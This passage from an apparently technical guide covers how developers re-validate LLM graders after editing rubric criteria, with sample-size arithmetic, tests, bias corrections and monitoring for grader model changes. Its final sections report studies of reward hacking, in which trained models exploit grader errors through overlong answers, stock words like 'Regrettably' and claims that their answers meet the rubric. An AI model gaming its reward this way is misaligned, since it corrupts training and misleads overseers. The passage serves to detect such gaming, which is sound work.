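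A good grader can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 1%, it has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 60 cases, and one error raises the bound from 5% to nearly 8%. A developer needs 93 cases to allow for one error and still claim an error rate below 5%. The same grader would then pass about three times in four.

Mistakes in the labels have the same effect. If the experts mislabel 2% of the flip cases, a perfect grader has a 70% chance of appearing to make at least one error in 60 cases. The experts should recheck the apparent errors, mixed with cases the grader seemed to get right, so that they don't know which are which.

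Developers also often edit several criteria at once. If they edit ten, they need about 104 clean flip cases for each criterion to be 95% confident that the 5% claim is true of all ten.

High overall agreement can't replace any of this. The models that Tang and Qu tested as checkers agreed with people on nearly all the English pairs but missed most of the bad ones.

### Comparing two wordings

Suppose the developers have two drafts of the revised apology criterion that mean the same thing and want to know which one the grader applies more accurately. They can use the same expert labels to test both. On 100 responses, the grader is right on 91 with draft A and on 82 with draft B. It is right with both drafts on 79 responses and wrong with both on 6, so these 85 don't help the developers choose between the drafts. Of the other 15, it is right only with A on 12 and only with B on 3.

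If the drafts were equally good, each of the 15 would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{15}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{15} \approx 0.035$$

This is fairly good evidence for draft A, but it is fragile, because $p$ would be 0.12 if one of the 12 had gone the other way. For small samples, Arawjo recommends McNemar's mid-p test, which is slightly less strict. It counts the observed split at half weight and gives $p = 0.021$ here.

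Miller explains that keeping the results paired matters because cases that are hard with one draft tend to be hard with the other. If the developers treated 91% and 82% as results from separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.4 to 18.4 percentage points. With the pairing, it runs from 1.6 to 16.4.

Miller also advises working out beforehand whether a test is large enough to detect the expected difference. Suppose that when only one draft grades a response correctly, it is draft A 80% of the time. The developers then need about 20 such cases for an 80% chance of a significant result. That takes about 133 labels if the drafts differ on 15% of responses, and 400 if they differ on 5%. Drafts that differ only in punctuation may therefore not be worth comparing, since they may rarely produce different grades.

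Comparing many drafts is harder still. Arawjo ran eight prompts on 120 support tickets with known categories, then repeatedly drew 20 tickets to simulate a small test. Picking the highest-scoring prompt gave a suboptimal choice in 43% of draws. After correcting for the 28 possible pairwise comparisons, Arawjo could rule out even the worst prompt in only 3% of draws with 20 tickets, but in 97% with 80.

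The winning draft's score is also slightly too high because the developers chose that draft for doing well on these cases, so they need fresh labels to report its accuracy. Arawjo applies the same rule to informal changes, such as looking through a few disagreements and adjusting the prompt.

### Several labels on one case

A second expert helps to find mistakes, but does not double the sample. Let $x_i$ be the chance that a qualified expert would agree with the grader on response $i$. Let $V_x$ be the variance of these chances across responses, and $V_e$ the average variance of a single expert's verdict around them. Miller breaks down the variance of a test score in this way for repeated answers from a model, and the same arithmetic applies to labels. With $K$ independent experts on each of $n$ responses, the variance of the estimated agreement is

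$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_x + \frac{V_e}{K}\right) = \frac{K V_x + V_e}{B}, \qquad B = nK$$

where $B$ is the total number of labels. Adding experts reduces only $V_e$, so for a fixed $B$ the variance is smallest with one label per response. In Miller's example, the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes $V_x$ equal to 1/12 and $V_e$ equal to 1/6. One hundred labels then give a standard error of 5.0 percentage points on 100 responses, 5.8 on 50 responses with two labels each, and 10.0 on ten responses with ten labels each.

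Experiments mostly favor labeling more items over labeling the same items repeatedly. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating $n$ documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested 15 fixed budgets, and spreading the budget across items did better than concentrating it on fewer items at all 15, significantly so at 14. A second additional vote on the same item also improved predictions of the remaining votes much less than the first.

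The opposite advice, to collect more labels on fewer items, applies when the claim is about how much people disagree. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) compares AI models using the full spread of human responses instead of a single label per item. With this method and a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than fewer responses on more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that the required budget grows further once the analysis accounts for each rater's habits across items. On one toxicity data set, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20. These results matter for re-validation mainly when developers want to measure how often experts would accept either verdict.

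For most re-validations, one expert label per ordinary response is enough, provided a second expert labels a subset to estimate how often labels are wrong. Flip cases should get two labels each because a single mistake changes the conclusion so much. Sixty flip cases then need 120 labels, but the sample size is still 60.

### Related cases

The formulas for agreement and flip cases assume that each case is independent of the others. Cases written from the same request often aren't, because a grader that misreads one version is likely to misread the next. If each group contains $m$ related cases and the grader's errors within a group have correlation $r$, then $n$ cases carry about as much information as

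$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent ones. Suppose the 60 flip cases are three versions each of 20 requests. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as 30 cases, and a clean result bounds the error rate at 9.5% instead of 5%. If the grader always treats all three versions alike, they count as 20, and the bound is 14%. A clean result contains no errors from which to estimate $r$, so the developer has to assume a value or, more safely, count requests instead of cases.

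The effect can be large. Miller recalculated the standard errors of models' scores on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by only 10%.

Running a grader five times on 60 responses produces 300 verdicts but tests only 60 responses. Grading each response under several paraphrases of the rubric doesn't add responses either, so uncertainty estimates should resample whole responses with all their verdicts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats paraphrased questions the same way, resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases.

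### Correcting a pass rate

Developers may also want to know how many responses meet the revised criterion. The grader can judge all of them, but its errors distort the total. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the grader passes a share $q_1$ of the true passes (its sensitivity) and wrongly passes a share $1-q_0$ of the true fails, where $q_0$ is its specificity. It therefore reports

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

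*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes this correction from research on medical screening. If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 reports a pass rate of 0.70, the estimated true rate is 0.50/0.75, or about 0.67.

A grader's raw pass rate can be too high or too low. SkillsMP's *Validate Evaluator*, a practical guide to testing graders, gives an example with a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.88, where a reported pass rate of 80% is corrected to 85%. Raw rates tend to be too high when few responses deserve to pass and too low when most do, so they usually understate the effect of an edit. With the rates assumed earlier for the apology criterion, the true pass rate falls from 90% to 18%, but a grader that is right on 90% of true passes and 90% of true fails would report a fall from 82% to 24%.

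Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from the labelled sample. If experts label $m_1$ true passes and $m_0$ true fails, and the grader judges $n$ other responses, the variance of the corrected rate, with the estimates filled in, is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right], \qquad J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$$

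With expert labels on 100 true passes and 100 true fails, and grader verdicts on 10,000 other responses, the 95% interval for the corrected 0.67 is about 0.61 to 0.73, which includes the uncorrected 0.70. This interval uses the researchers' small-sample adjustment, which adds one correct and one wrong verdict to each group of labels. About 95% of the variance comes from the 200 labels, so having the grader judge a million more responses would hardly narrow the interval.

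The formula also shows which labels to collect. SkillsMP advises improving sensitivity first, but the term for specificity has the weight $(1-\theta)^2$, so specificity matters more when few responses pass. For a fixed number of labels, Lee and colleagues recommend a ratio of about

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{\hat p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat q_0}{1-\hat q_1}}$$

after a pilot with perhaps ten labels of each kind. With the grader above and a reported rate of 0.70, 200 labels should include about 92 true fails. If the reported rate were 0.30, they should include about 165.

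In simulations with 200 labels, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few pass rates. In a test on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, the corrected intervals were also reliable but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

The correction assumes that the grader makes the same kinds of error, at the same rates, on the labelled responses as on the rest. A gold set full of boundary cases breaks this assumption because the grader will make more errors on it than on ordinary traffic, so the formula will correct too much. The developer should therefore draw the labelled passes and fails at random from ordinary traffic, or weight them to match its mix. Choosing which responses to label based on the grader's verdict also distorts the estimates of sensitivity and specificity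 unless the developer applies weights.

Developers sometimes want to claim only that failures are rare, for example that fewer than 5% of responses break the revised criterion. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests such claims by adjusting the threshold to account for the grader's estimated error rates. With the sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.80 above, the grader would flag 8.75% of responses if the true failure rate were exactly 5%. The threshold for the flagged share must therefore be somewhat below 8.75%, to allow for uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity estimates.

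A corrected rate applies to a whole set of responses and doesn't show which verdicts were wrong, so it can't fix the rewards that individual responses receive in training.

### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference estimates the same pass rate without a separate sensitivity and specificity. The grader judges all $N$ responses, and experts label a random $n$ of them. The estimate is the grader's pass rate plus the average difference between expert and grader on the labelled responses:

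$$\hat\theta_{\text{PP}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

Here $f$ is the grader's verdict and $y$ is the expert's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For example, the grader might pass 70% of 10,000 responses. If it passes 144 of a labelled sample of 200 and the experts pass 138, its pass rate on the sample is 3 percentage points higher than theirs, so the estimate is 70% minus 3 points, or 67%. PPI++, a refinement of this method, gives the grader's verdicts less weight if they predict the experts' verdicts poorly.

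*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) derives a similar method from survey statistics, where it is called two-stage sampling. The grader first judges every response, then experts label a random sample of them. Because the developers set each response's chance of receiving an expert label, a poor grader makes the estimate less precise but doesn't invalidate it.

Kim's formula for the variance and Arawjo's for the effective number of labels turn out to be the same after rearrangement:

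$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \dfrac{n}{N}\right)}$$

where $\rho^2$ is the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. In Kim's main example, $\rho^2$ is 0.70, and 65 expert labels plus 2,000 grader verdicts are as precise as 200 expert labels alone. With only 400 verdicts, the developer needs just under 100 labels. The table applies the formula to other graders.

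| $\rho^2$ | Expert labels needed with 2,000 verdicts, to match 200 labels alone | Minimum with unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 164 | 160 |
| 0.4 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 20 |

A check needs at least $n^*(1-\rho^2)$ expert labels, where $n^*$ is the number needed without a grader and $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the expert labels. Beyond a few thousand grader verdicts, adding more barely reduces the number of expert labels needed.

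The developer must assume a value of $\rho^2$ before collecting the labels, and a value measured under the old wording may be too high. If the developer plans for 0.70 and collects 65 labels, but the grader achieves only 0.40 on the edited criterion, those labels give the precision of about 106 labels instead of 200. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value.

Experts can also concentrate on the responses where the grader is weakest, which after an edit are probably those the edit affects. In one of Kim's examples, $\rho^2$ is 0.8 on half of 1,000 responses and 0.3 on the other half. The design that needs the fewest labels has experts label 33 responses from the first half and 61 from the second, for a total of 94, compared with about 101 if they sampled both halves equally. In Kim's comparisons the saving was at most 12.9%, so a simple random sample is often good enough.

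Prediction-powered inference is usually more precise than the correction based on sensitivity and specificity when the labelled responses are a random sample of the traffic in question. With the grader from the earlier example and 200 random labels, its margin of error is about 4.2 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for that correction and 6.5 for the expert labels alone. But as Lee and colleagues show, prediction-powered inference gives a biased estimate if the labelled responses have a different pass rate from the rest. A developer with a balanced gold set should therefore use the sensitivity and specificity correction or reweight the labels.

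Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert labels for each condition being compared, such as the trained model before and after the edit. The paper's software, evalstats, does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 per condition. In an invented example, a student adds rules for plainer writing to a feedback tool and has a grader give 60 outputs a score out of 25, with and without the rules. The grader's agreement with the expert labels is high (0.83, where 1 is perfect), but it gives higher scores to long answers, so its scores show no benefit from the rules (a difference of −0.08). Correcting the scores with 15 expert labels per condition changes the estimate to 1.43, close to the true gain of 1.5.

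The correction is needed even when agreement is high, because a grader can favour one condition over the other. In one of Arawjo's simulations with pass/fail verdicts, graders with a kappa of 0.81 led to false findings about 37% of the time.

### When a grader is too poor to help

In Arawjo's simulations, a $\rho^2$ of 0.4 made each expert label worth about 1.5 labels, and below 0.2 the gain was too small to justify the trouble. These values correspond to a kappa of about 0.6 and 0.43. A very poor grader can even make the estimate worse. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that for normally distributed data PPI++ beats expert labels alone only if

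$$|\rho| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

PPI++ uses the same few expert labels to estimate how much weight to give the grader's scores, so it improves on the labels alone only if the correlation $\rho$ between the scores and the labels is high enough. With 30 labels, $\rho$ must exceed 0.19, and with 100 it must exceed 0.10. Splitting the labels into halves avoids some bias but raises these thresholds to 0.28 and 0.14. Most graders in use would meet them overall, though perhaps not on a criterion they have misread.

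Overconfidence is a more common danger than a worse estimate. Mani and colleagues found that with 20 labels on protein-structure data, the nominal 95% intervals from the version without splitting contained the true value only 87% of the time, despite a correlation of 0.81. Perfect agreement on a small sample causes a similar problem, because the correction then assumes the grader makes no errors. Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases to each condition, one false pass and one false fail.

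Raw agreement is a poor guide to how many expert labels a grader can save. Suppose 90% of responses should pass, and a grader passes a random 95% of all responses. It agrees with the experts 86% of the time, but $\rho$ is zero and its verdicts save no labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a grader's agreement with the experts is at least 50% but no higher than the share of responses that should pass, $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5. Even the best method can then at most halve the number of expert labels. This limit applies to a grader with 90% agreement on a criterion that 90% of responses meet.

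In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with models from 2024, savings in expert labels exceeded a factor of two only when a strong model judged a much weaker one, or when the researchers used the grader's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts. They also note that this limit does not apply if judging is much easier than the task, as it may be for a criterion such as "contains an apology". *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports only a marginal gain from PPI++ on human preferences, which the model's preferences predicted weakly. A method that first identified the comparisons where model and human preferences tended to match did considerably better.

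None of these methods reduces the number of labels needed to show that the grader is right. They use its verdicts to estimate the average expert verdict, and a grader can be useful for that but useless as a source of rewards. If some flip cases should now pass and others should now fail, a grader that always applies the old rule gets every one of them wrong. But reversing its verdicts would give the correct ones, so $\rho$ is −1 and $\rho^2$ is 1, the highest possible value.

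### Rules of thumb

Practitioners' guides usually give a single number. Chrome for Developers recommends that experts label 30 to 50 samples, then 15 to 20 new ones for a final test. SkillsMP recommends about 100 labels for each kind of failure, half passes and half fails. It reserves 40 to 45 of them for the final test, so that test has about 20 passes and 20 fails. The table shows which conclusions different numbers of independent cases can support.

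| Cases | 95% interval if the grader is right on 90% | Highest plausible error rate if it makes no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% to 97% | 14% |
| 30 | 74% to 97% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 5.8% |
| 60 | 80% to 95% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 3.0% |

Twenty to thirty labels are enough to discover that a grader has badly misread a criterion. If it gets half of 20 flip cases wrong, the prompt can be fixed without collecting more labels. But that many labels can't show that a grader is good. SkillsMP's target is a sensitivity and specificity above 90%, with 80% as the minimum, but a grader with a true specificity of 80% has a 21% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 fails (90%) right. The final test needs closer to 100 fails than 20 to distinguish 80% from 90% with any confidence.

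The balance that SkillsMP recommends makes sense for measuring sensitivity and specificity, since a random sample might contain very few fails. But it doesn't ensure that the sample contains enough flip cases.

Chrome for Developers also says that 30 labels from an expert are "infinitely better" than 300 from non-experts. This is true if the non-experts share a misreading, because more labels then only make the wrong answer look more certain, but not if their mistakes are random. If non-experts mislabel 15% of responses at random and the developer knows this rate, their 300 labels estimate the accuracy of a grader that is right 90% of the time about as precisely as 77 expert labels would. Experts are still the better choice for re-validation because it is mostly a search for misreadings.

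The same guide suggests resampling the labelled data ten times to prove that a high score isn't luck. Ten resamples are far too few for a 95% interval, and Arawjo found that most such methods gave intervals that were too narrow on samples of fewer than 100. Resampling also doesn't help if the grader made no errors on the labelled data, because every resample will have no errors too.

For the apology criterion, a developer with 200 labels might use 60 for refusals to users who mention no distress, where the old rule gives the wrong verdict. Another 60 could go to unapologetic refusals to distressed users, the only cases that show whether the grader reads "only if" literally. At the rates assumed earlier, these refusals make up 1% of the log, and finding 60 at random would take 6,000 labels, so most would have to be written for the test. If the grader made no errors on either set, the upper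 bound on each error rate would be about 5%, at least for cases of the kind tested. The remaining 80 labels could go to random traffic. If the grader agreed with the experts on 90% of those, its true agreement rate would probably be between 81% and 95%.

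## Repeating the check after further edits, new grader versions and training

A successful check covers one prompt, one version of the grader and one collection of responses. It becomes less reliable when developers keep adjusting the prompt against the same labels, when a provider replaces the model behind the grader, or when training changes the responses the grader judges.

### Tuning on the same gold set

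When developers tune a grader's prompt on the gold set, some of the edits they keep correct a real misreading, while others raise the score only because they happen to change the verdicts on a few gold cases. Suppose 20 drafts of a prompt all have a true accuracy of 85% and make their mistakes on different responses. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 91% on 100 labelled responses. Real drafts share many of their mistakes, so the best score is usually inflated by less than this.

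Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) measured such a loss in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* They needed a grader to score, from 1 to 5, how faithfully generated sentences followed a set of supplied facts. They labelled 540 outputs by hand and repeatedly edited the prompt to bring DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores closer to those labels. Then they gave the final prompt to five graders and tested them on the same 540 outputs and on 108 held-out outputs. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa.

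| Grader | 540 tuning labels | 108 held-out labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 |

DeepSeek, whose mistakes had guided the edits, was the only grader that did much worse on the held-out outputs, and the researchers suspect overfitting. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 108 labels, but the other graders' steady results suggest that these outputs weren't simply harder. The choice of grader also affected the study's main result, which was how much faithfulness falls when the supplied facts are false. It fell by 0.177 points when DeepSeek graded the outputs and by 0.049 when Kimi did.

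Copying gold cases into the prompt as worked examples is the most direct way to overfit. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) tested this with made-up labels, using prompts with 0, 2, 4 or 8 of the validation examples. Prompts that reused more of these examples had inflated accuracy on the validation set and poor accuracy on held-out data. Any gold case used as an example in the rubric should therefore be removed from the test set.

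### Separate labels for tuning and testing

The usual remedy is to divide the labels into a tuning set and a test set before tuning starts. Developers can read and reuse the tuning labels as often as they like, but they save the test labels for the end. All responses to one request should go in the same set, including both halves of a minimal pair, because a prompt tuned on one half will probably do well on the other.

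*AutoRefine* (2026), a system that tunes graders of computer code, splits its labels into training, validation and test sets. A language model reads each disagreement on the roughly 125 training cases and proposes edits to the prompt. The system uses the validation set to choose which version to keep and the test set for the final measurement. The loop runs at most five times. Every new reason to fail a response must come with a new reason to pass one, which stops the grader from becoming steadily stricter. That rule suits a fixed standard, but it could work against a rubric edit meant to make a criterion stricter.

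Arawjo notes that systems for aligning graders with people rarely hold out labelled samples for testing. Even when developers do, the test set can be tiny. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) tuned a grader on 20 labelled samples and tested it on 10. The grader's alignment score rose from 0.80 to 0.86, but disagreements on completeness fell only from seven to five.

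### How often a test set can be reused

New expert labels are expensive, so developers will want to reuse a held-out test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows how they can do this safely. They may use the tuning data however they like, but can consult the test set only through an algorithm that limits what it reveals about that set. One of the paper's guarantees depends on how few bits it would take to record everything the developers have learned from the test set.

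A simple version of the argument applies to graders. Let $M$ be the number of different final prompts that the test results could have led the developers to. With $n$ independent test labels and 95% confidence, the final prompt's measured agreement exceeds its true agreement by at most

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/0.05)}{2n}}$$

The table applies this to 200 test labels and ten rounds of testing.

| What the developers learn from the test set | $M$ | Largest plausible overestimate |
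|---|---|---|
| One result, for a prompt already chosen | 1 | 8.7 points |
| Pass or fail each round, stopping at the first pass | 10 | 11.5 points |
| Pass or fail each round, with a free choice of prompt afterwards | 1,024 | 15.8 points |
| The exact score each round, with a free choice of prompt afterwards | $201^{10}$ | 37.4 points |

These are worst cases, and the last is so loose that it guarantees almost nothing. The second row describes an easy safeguard, in which a colleague or a script keeps the labels and reports to the developers only whether a prompt has reached a target fixed in advance. $M$ is also 10 if the developers write ten prompts before the first test, even if they see every score, because they can't write new prompts in response. Developers who read individual disagreements learn far more than they would from a score, and can then use the set only for tuning.

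*The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the reusable holdout can handle only a limited number of bad hypotheses, and that this limit grows with the square of the holdout set's size.

In practice, reuse can do less damage than the theory allows. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) discusses CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on a new test set for CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on one for ImageNet, but mostly because the new images differed slightly from the old ones. Models trained on the same benchmark also tend to make similar predictions, which leaves less noise to exploit. This is only mildly reassuring for a gold set of 200 responses, since those benchmarks have tens of thousands of test images.

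A test set should become tuning data once anyone has edited the prompt after reading its cases. It should also be replaced if the same grader and prompt score clearly lower on a fresh sample of similar responses. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends refreshing test sets periodically regardless. Developers can prepare by having the experts label several batches at once and using one per release, although an edit that changes which verdicts are correct also makes the unused labels out of date.

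### When the grader itself changes

Many developers use a grader through a company's API, and the company can replace the model. *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preregistered audit, measured how such replacements change scores. Twelve graders, including five pairs of older and newer models, each scored 977 Brazilian school essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A positive shift within a pair means the newer model was more lenient.

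| Change of grader | Shift in mean score | Change in weighted kappa with human scores (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

The largest shift was 13% of the scale. Newer models were sometimes stricter and sometimes more lenient. They agreed with people better in two cases and worse in two, so a developer can't assume that an upgrade will improve agreement.

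A small fixed set of essays, called anchors, is enough to detect most of these shifts. The developer scores the same essays with both versions and tests whether the average difference is zero. With 20 essays, the test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, while the 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. The test requires no human labels, but it can't show which version is better.

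Human scores on the anchor essays can also be used to correct the graders' scores. The graders' typical error was 191 points without correction. Subtracting each grader's average error on 10, 30 or 100 anchors reduced this to 167, 162 and 160 points, respectively. The best method tested, a linear adjustment, reduced it to 154 with 100 anchors. Thirty to 100 anchors were enough to remove most of the error that any of the methods could remove, but this was a small part of the total. The rest came largely from disagreements about individual essays, which shifting the scale can't fix. The anchor tests were exploratory additions to the registered study.

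The correction can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. With a pass mark of 600, the older Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Correcting its average with 100 anchors cut this to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%.

Average scores can hide a worse failure, in which the grader scores nearly every response the same. In the experiments for *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, an updated version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of 300 research proposals one score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal and still distinguished good work from bad on code reviews. The paper proposes an audit of about 200 grading calls on cases from the developer's own field. If nearly all the scores are equal, the developer should not use the new grader. If the ranking of the responses has changed more than it does between two runs of the same version, the developer has to score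 them again. Adjusting the scale is enough only if the ranking has stayed stable and the average alone has moved.

### Separating a new grader from a new wording

If developers edit a criterion and change the grader in the same release, either change could explain a drop in agreement. To find out which, they can run both graders with both wordings on the same responses and score each result against the expert labels for that wording. The figures in this invented example are accuracy on the flip cases.

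| | Old wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 94% | 90% |
| New grader | 93% | 71% |

A developer who compared only the old release with the new one would see a drop of 23 points. But the revised wording costs the old grader only 4 points, and the new grader does only 1 point worse on the old wording. The other 18 points come from the combination. If $A_{gw}$ is the accuracy of grader $g$ on wording $w$, each either old (o) or new (n), this interaction is

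$$I = (A_{nn} - A_{no}) - (A_{on} - A_{oo}) = (71 - 93) - (90 - 94) = -18$$

Here the new grader may be applying the old rule. The developers could keep the old grader for now, or rewrite the criterion and test again. If both graders had done badly on the revised wording, the developers should suspect the wording first. They should attribute the problem to the upgrade if the new grader had done badly on both the old and revised wording.

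In one such interaction, paraphrasing the prompt had no effect on the older Mistral-Small's scores but partly repaired the new version, raising the standard deviation of its scores from 0.31 to 0.53. Testing the paraphrase on the old version alone would have suggested that the wording didn't matter.

Developers can make this comparison only while the old grader is still available. During the essay audit, the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 before the model could score the English essays. Developers should save every verdict from the old grader and run it on the revised wording before the provider withdraws it.

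### Watching for unannounced changes

A provider may also update a model without telling anyone. If average scores then fall, either the responses have become worse or the grader has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by mixing human-labelled anchors into the stream of responses. The anchors never change, so any change in their scores must come from the grader or its prompt.

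Checking the anchors continually creates a statistical problem, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will eventually sound an alarm if someone repeats it after every new score. In Li's experiments, a common test of this kind gave false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li instead multiplies together one factor for each anchor that the grader scores again:

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_i\,(q_0 - g_i)\big)$$

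Here $g_i$ is the gap between the grader's score and the human label, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $q_0$ is the average gap when monitoring began, and $\lambda_i$ is a weight chosen from earlier results only. If the grader hasn't changed, each factor averages 1, and the chance that $W_n$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however often anyone checks it. This version detects a stricter grader, and reversing the sign detects a more lenient one. For one criterion monitored in both directions, with a 5% limit on false alarms, the alarm threshold is 40.

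A second monitor tracks the ordinary responses. If both monitors raise an alarm within a set interval, the method attributes the change to the grader, because a changed grader also corrupts the scores of ordinary responses. It detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs, and correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs after a change to a stricter prompt. The second result shows that anchors alone aren't enough to distinguish a new model from new wording, which still requires testing all four combinations of old and new models with old and new prompts.

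### How training exploits the grader

Anchors also can't show how a grader handles responses unlike them, and training produces such responses. Suppose a grader's only error on the revised apology criterion is failing to count "Regrettably, I can't help with that" as an apology. If another criterion rewards a warm tone, the model can earn both rewards by writing "Regrettably". If the share of refusals to untroubled users containing that word rises from 1% to 40% during training, the grader's accuracy on those refusals falls from 99% to 60%, but its accuracy on the old gold set stays at 99%.

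Graders can become less accurate even if nobody trains against them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect graders, cites a grader whose specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models it judged became stronger. That grader had no access to reference answers. The review also suggests that tests on fixed responses may understate how often training finds exploitable errors, but notes that nobody has measured this directly.

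A test before training may reveal little about how a grader will behave during training, as an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues shows. On about 3,200 expert labels for medical responses, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, had a macro F1 of 76.3, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, had 80.2. After training began, the weak grader gave about seven times as many credits that all three reference models rejected. The rejected share of the strong grader's new credits stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions, with no upward trend.

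The reward from the weak grader kept rising after the model had stopped improving. The model's HealthBench score, graded by another model, peaked at 0.293 after 200 training steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of the earlier gain.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger reversal. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with Doubao-mini as the grader. Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long, and one included the instruction to call an ambulance only after 2,000 characters of other advice.

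Better grading would not have prevented most of that fall. DeepSeek V4 Pro graded both sets of criteria, so the difference came mainly from what the criteria covered and how the reward combined them. Requiring related criteria to be met together, with added conditions for failure, raised the second score from 26.0 to 36.8. The graders also disagreed more over time. A grader from the same family as the training grader passed some of the physicians' criteria that DeepSeek did not pass, and the share of such criteria rose from about a quarter to nearly half.

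Both experiments used language models in place of experts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their reference models with expert labels, but on responses from GPT-4 models rather than from the models they trained. The results are therefore strong evidence that graders come to disagree during training, but weaker evidence of how experts would judge the trained models.

*PROBE* (2026), a study of whether AI agents follow policies, checked a training grader against human labels. Two of the researchers labelled 208 cases and disagreed on one. On the other 207, the grader reported violations in 77% and the researchers in 20%. The grader wrongly flagged 121 cases and missed 4 violations, so part of the training reward had penalised acceptable behaviour.

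In the study by Plesner and colleagues, training often succeeded despite imperfect graders. This is the main evidence that grader errors may not matter much. But the study used the same reference models to measure both the graders and the trained models, and Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out shared biases as the responses change.

### Fresh labels during training

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to watch for exploitation. Every 20 training steps, the training grader and a stronger model from another family grade the same new responses. The researchers track the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that only the training grader passes. This check can be run often, but the two graders may make the same mistakes. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak and strong graders made nearly the same kinds of errors, though in very different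 numbers.

Developers therefore also need expert labels on responses from the model in training. A random sample shows how accurate the grader is now. A second sample, of the kinds of response that recently started passing the edited criterion, is more likely to reveal what the model has learned to exploit. For the apology criterion, that sample would soon contain many refusals beginning with "Regrettably".

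Some exploits are easy to search for once someone has noticed them. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models had learned to state that their answers were correct or met the rubric. The researchers found these responses by keyword and had a model regrade them with instructions not to reward the claims alone, which lowered the scores. In one run, all eight responses received full marks for 41.2% of requests, so the rubric scores no longer distinguished between those responses.

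### What developers document and publish

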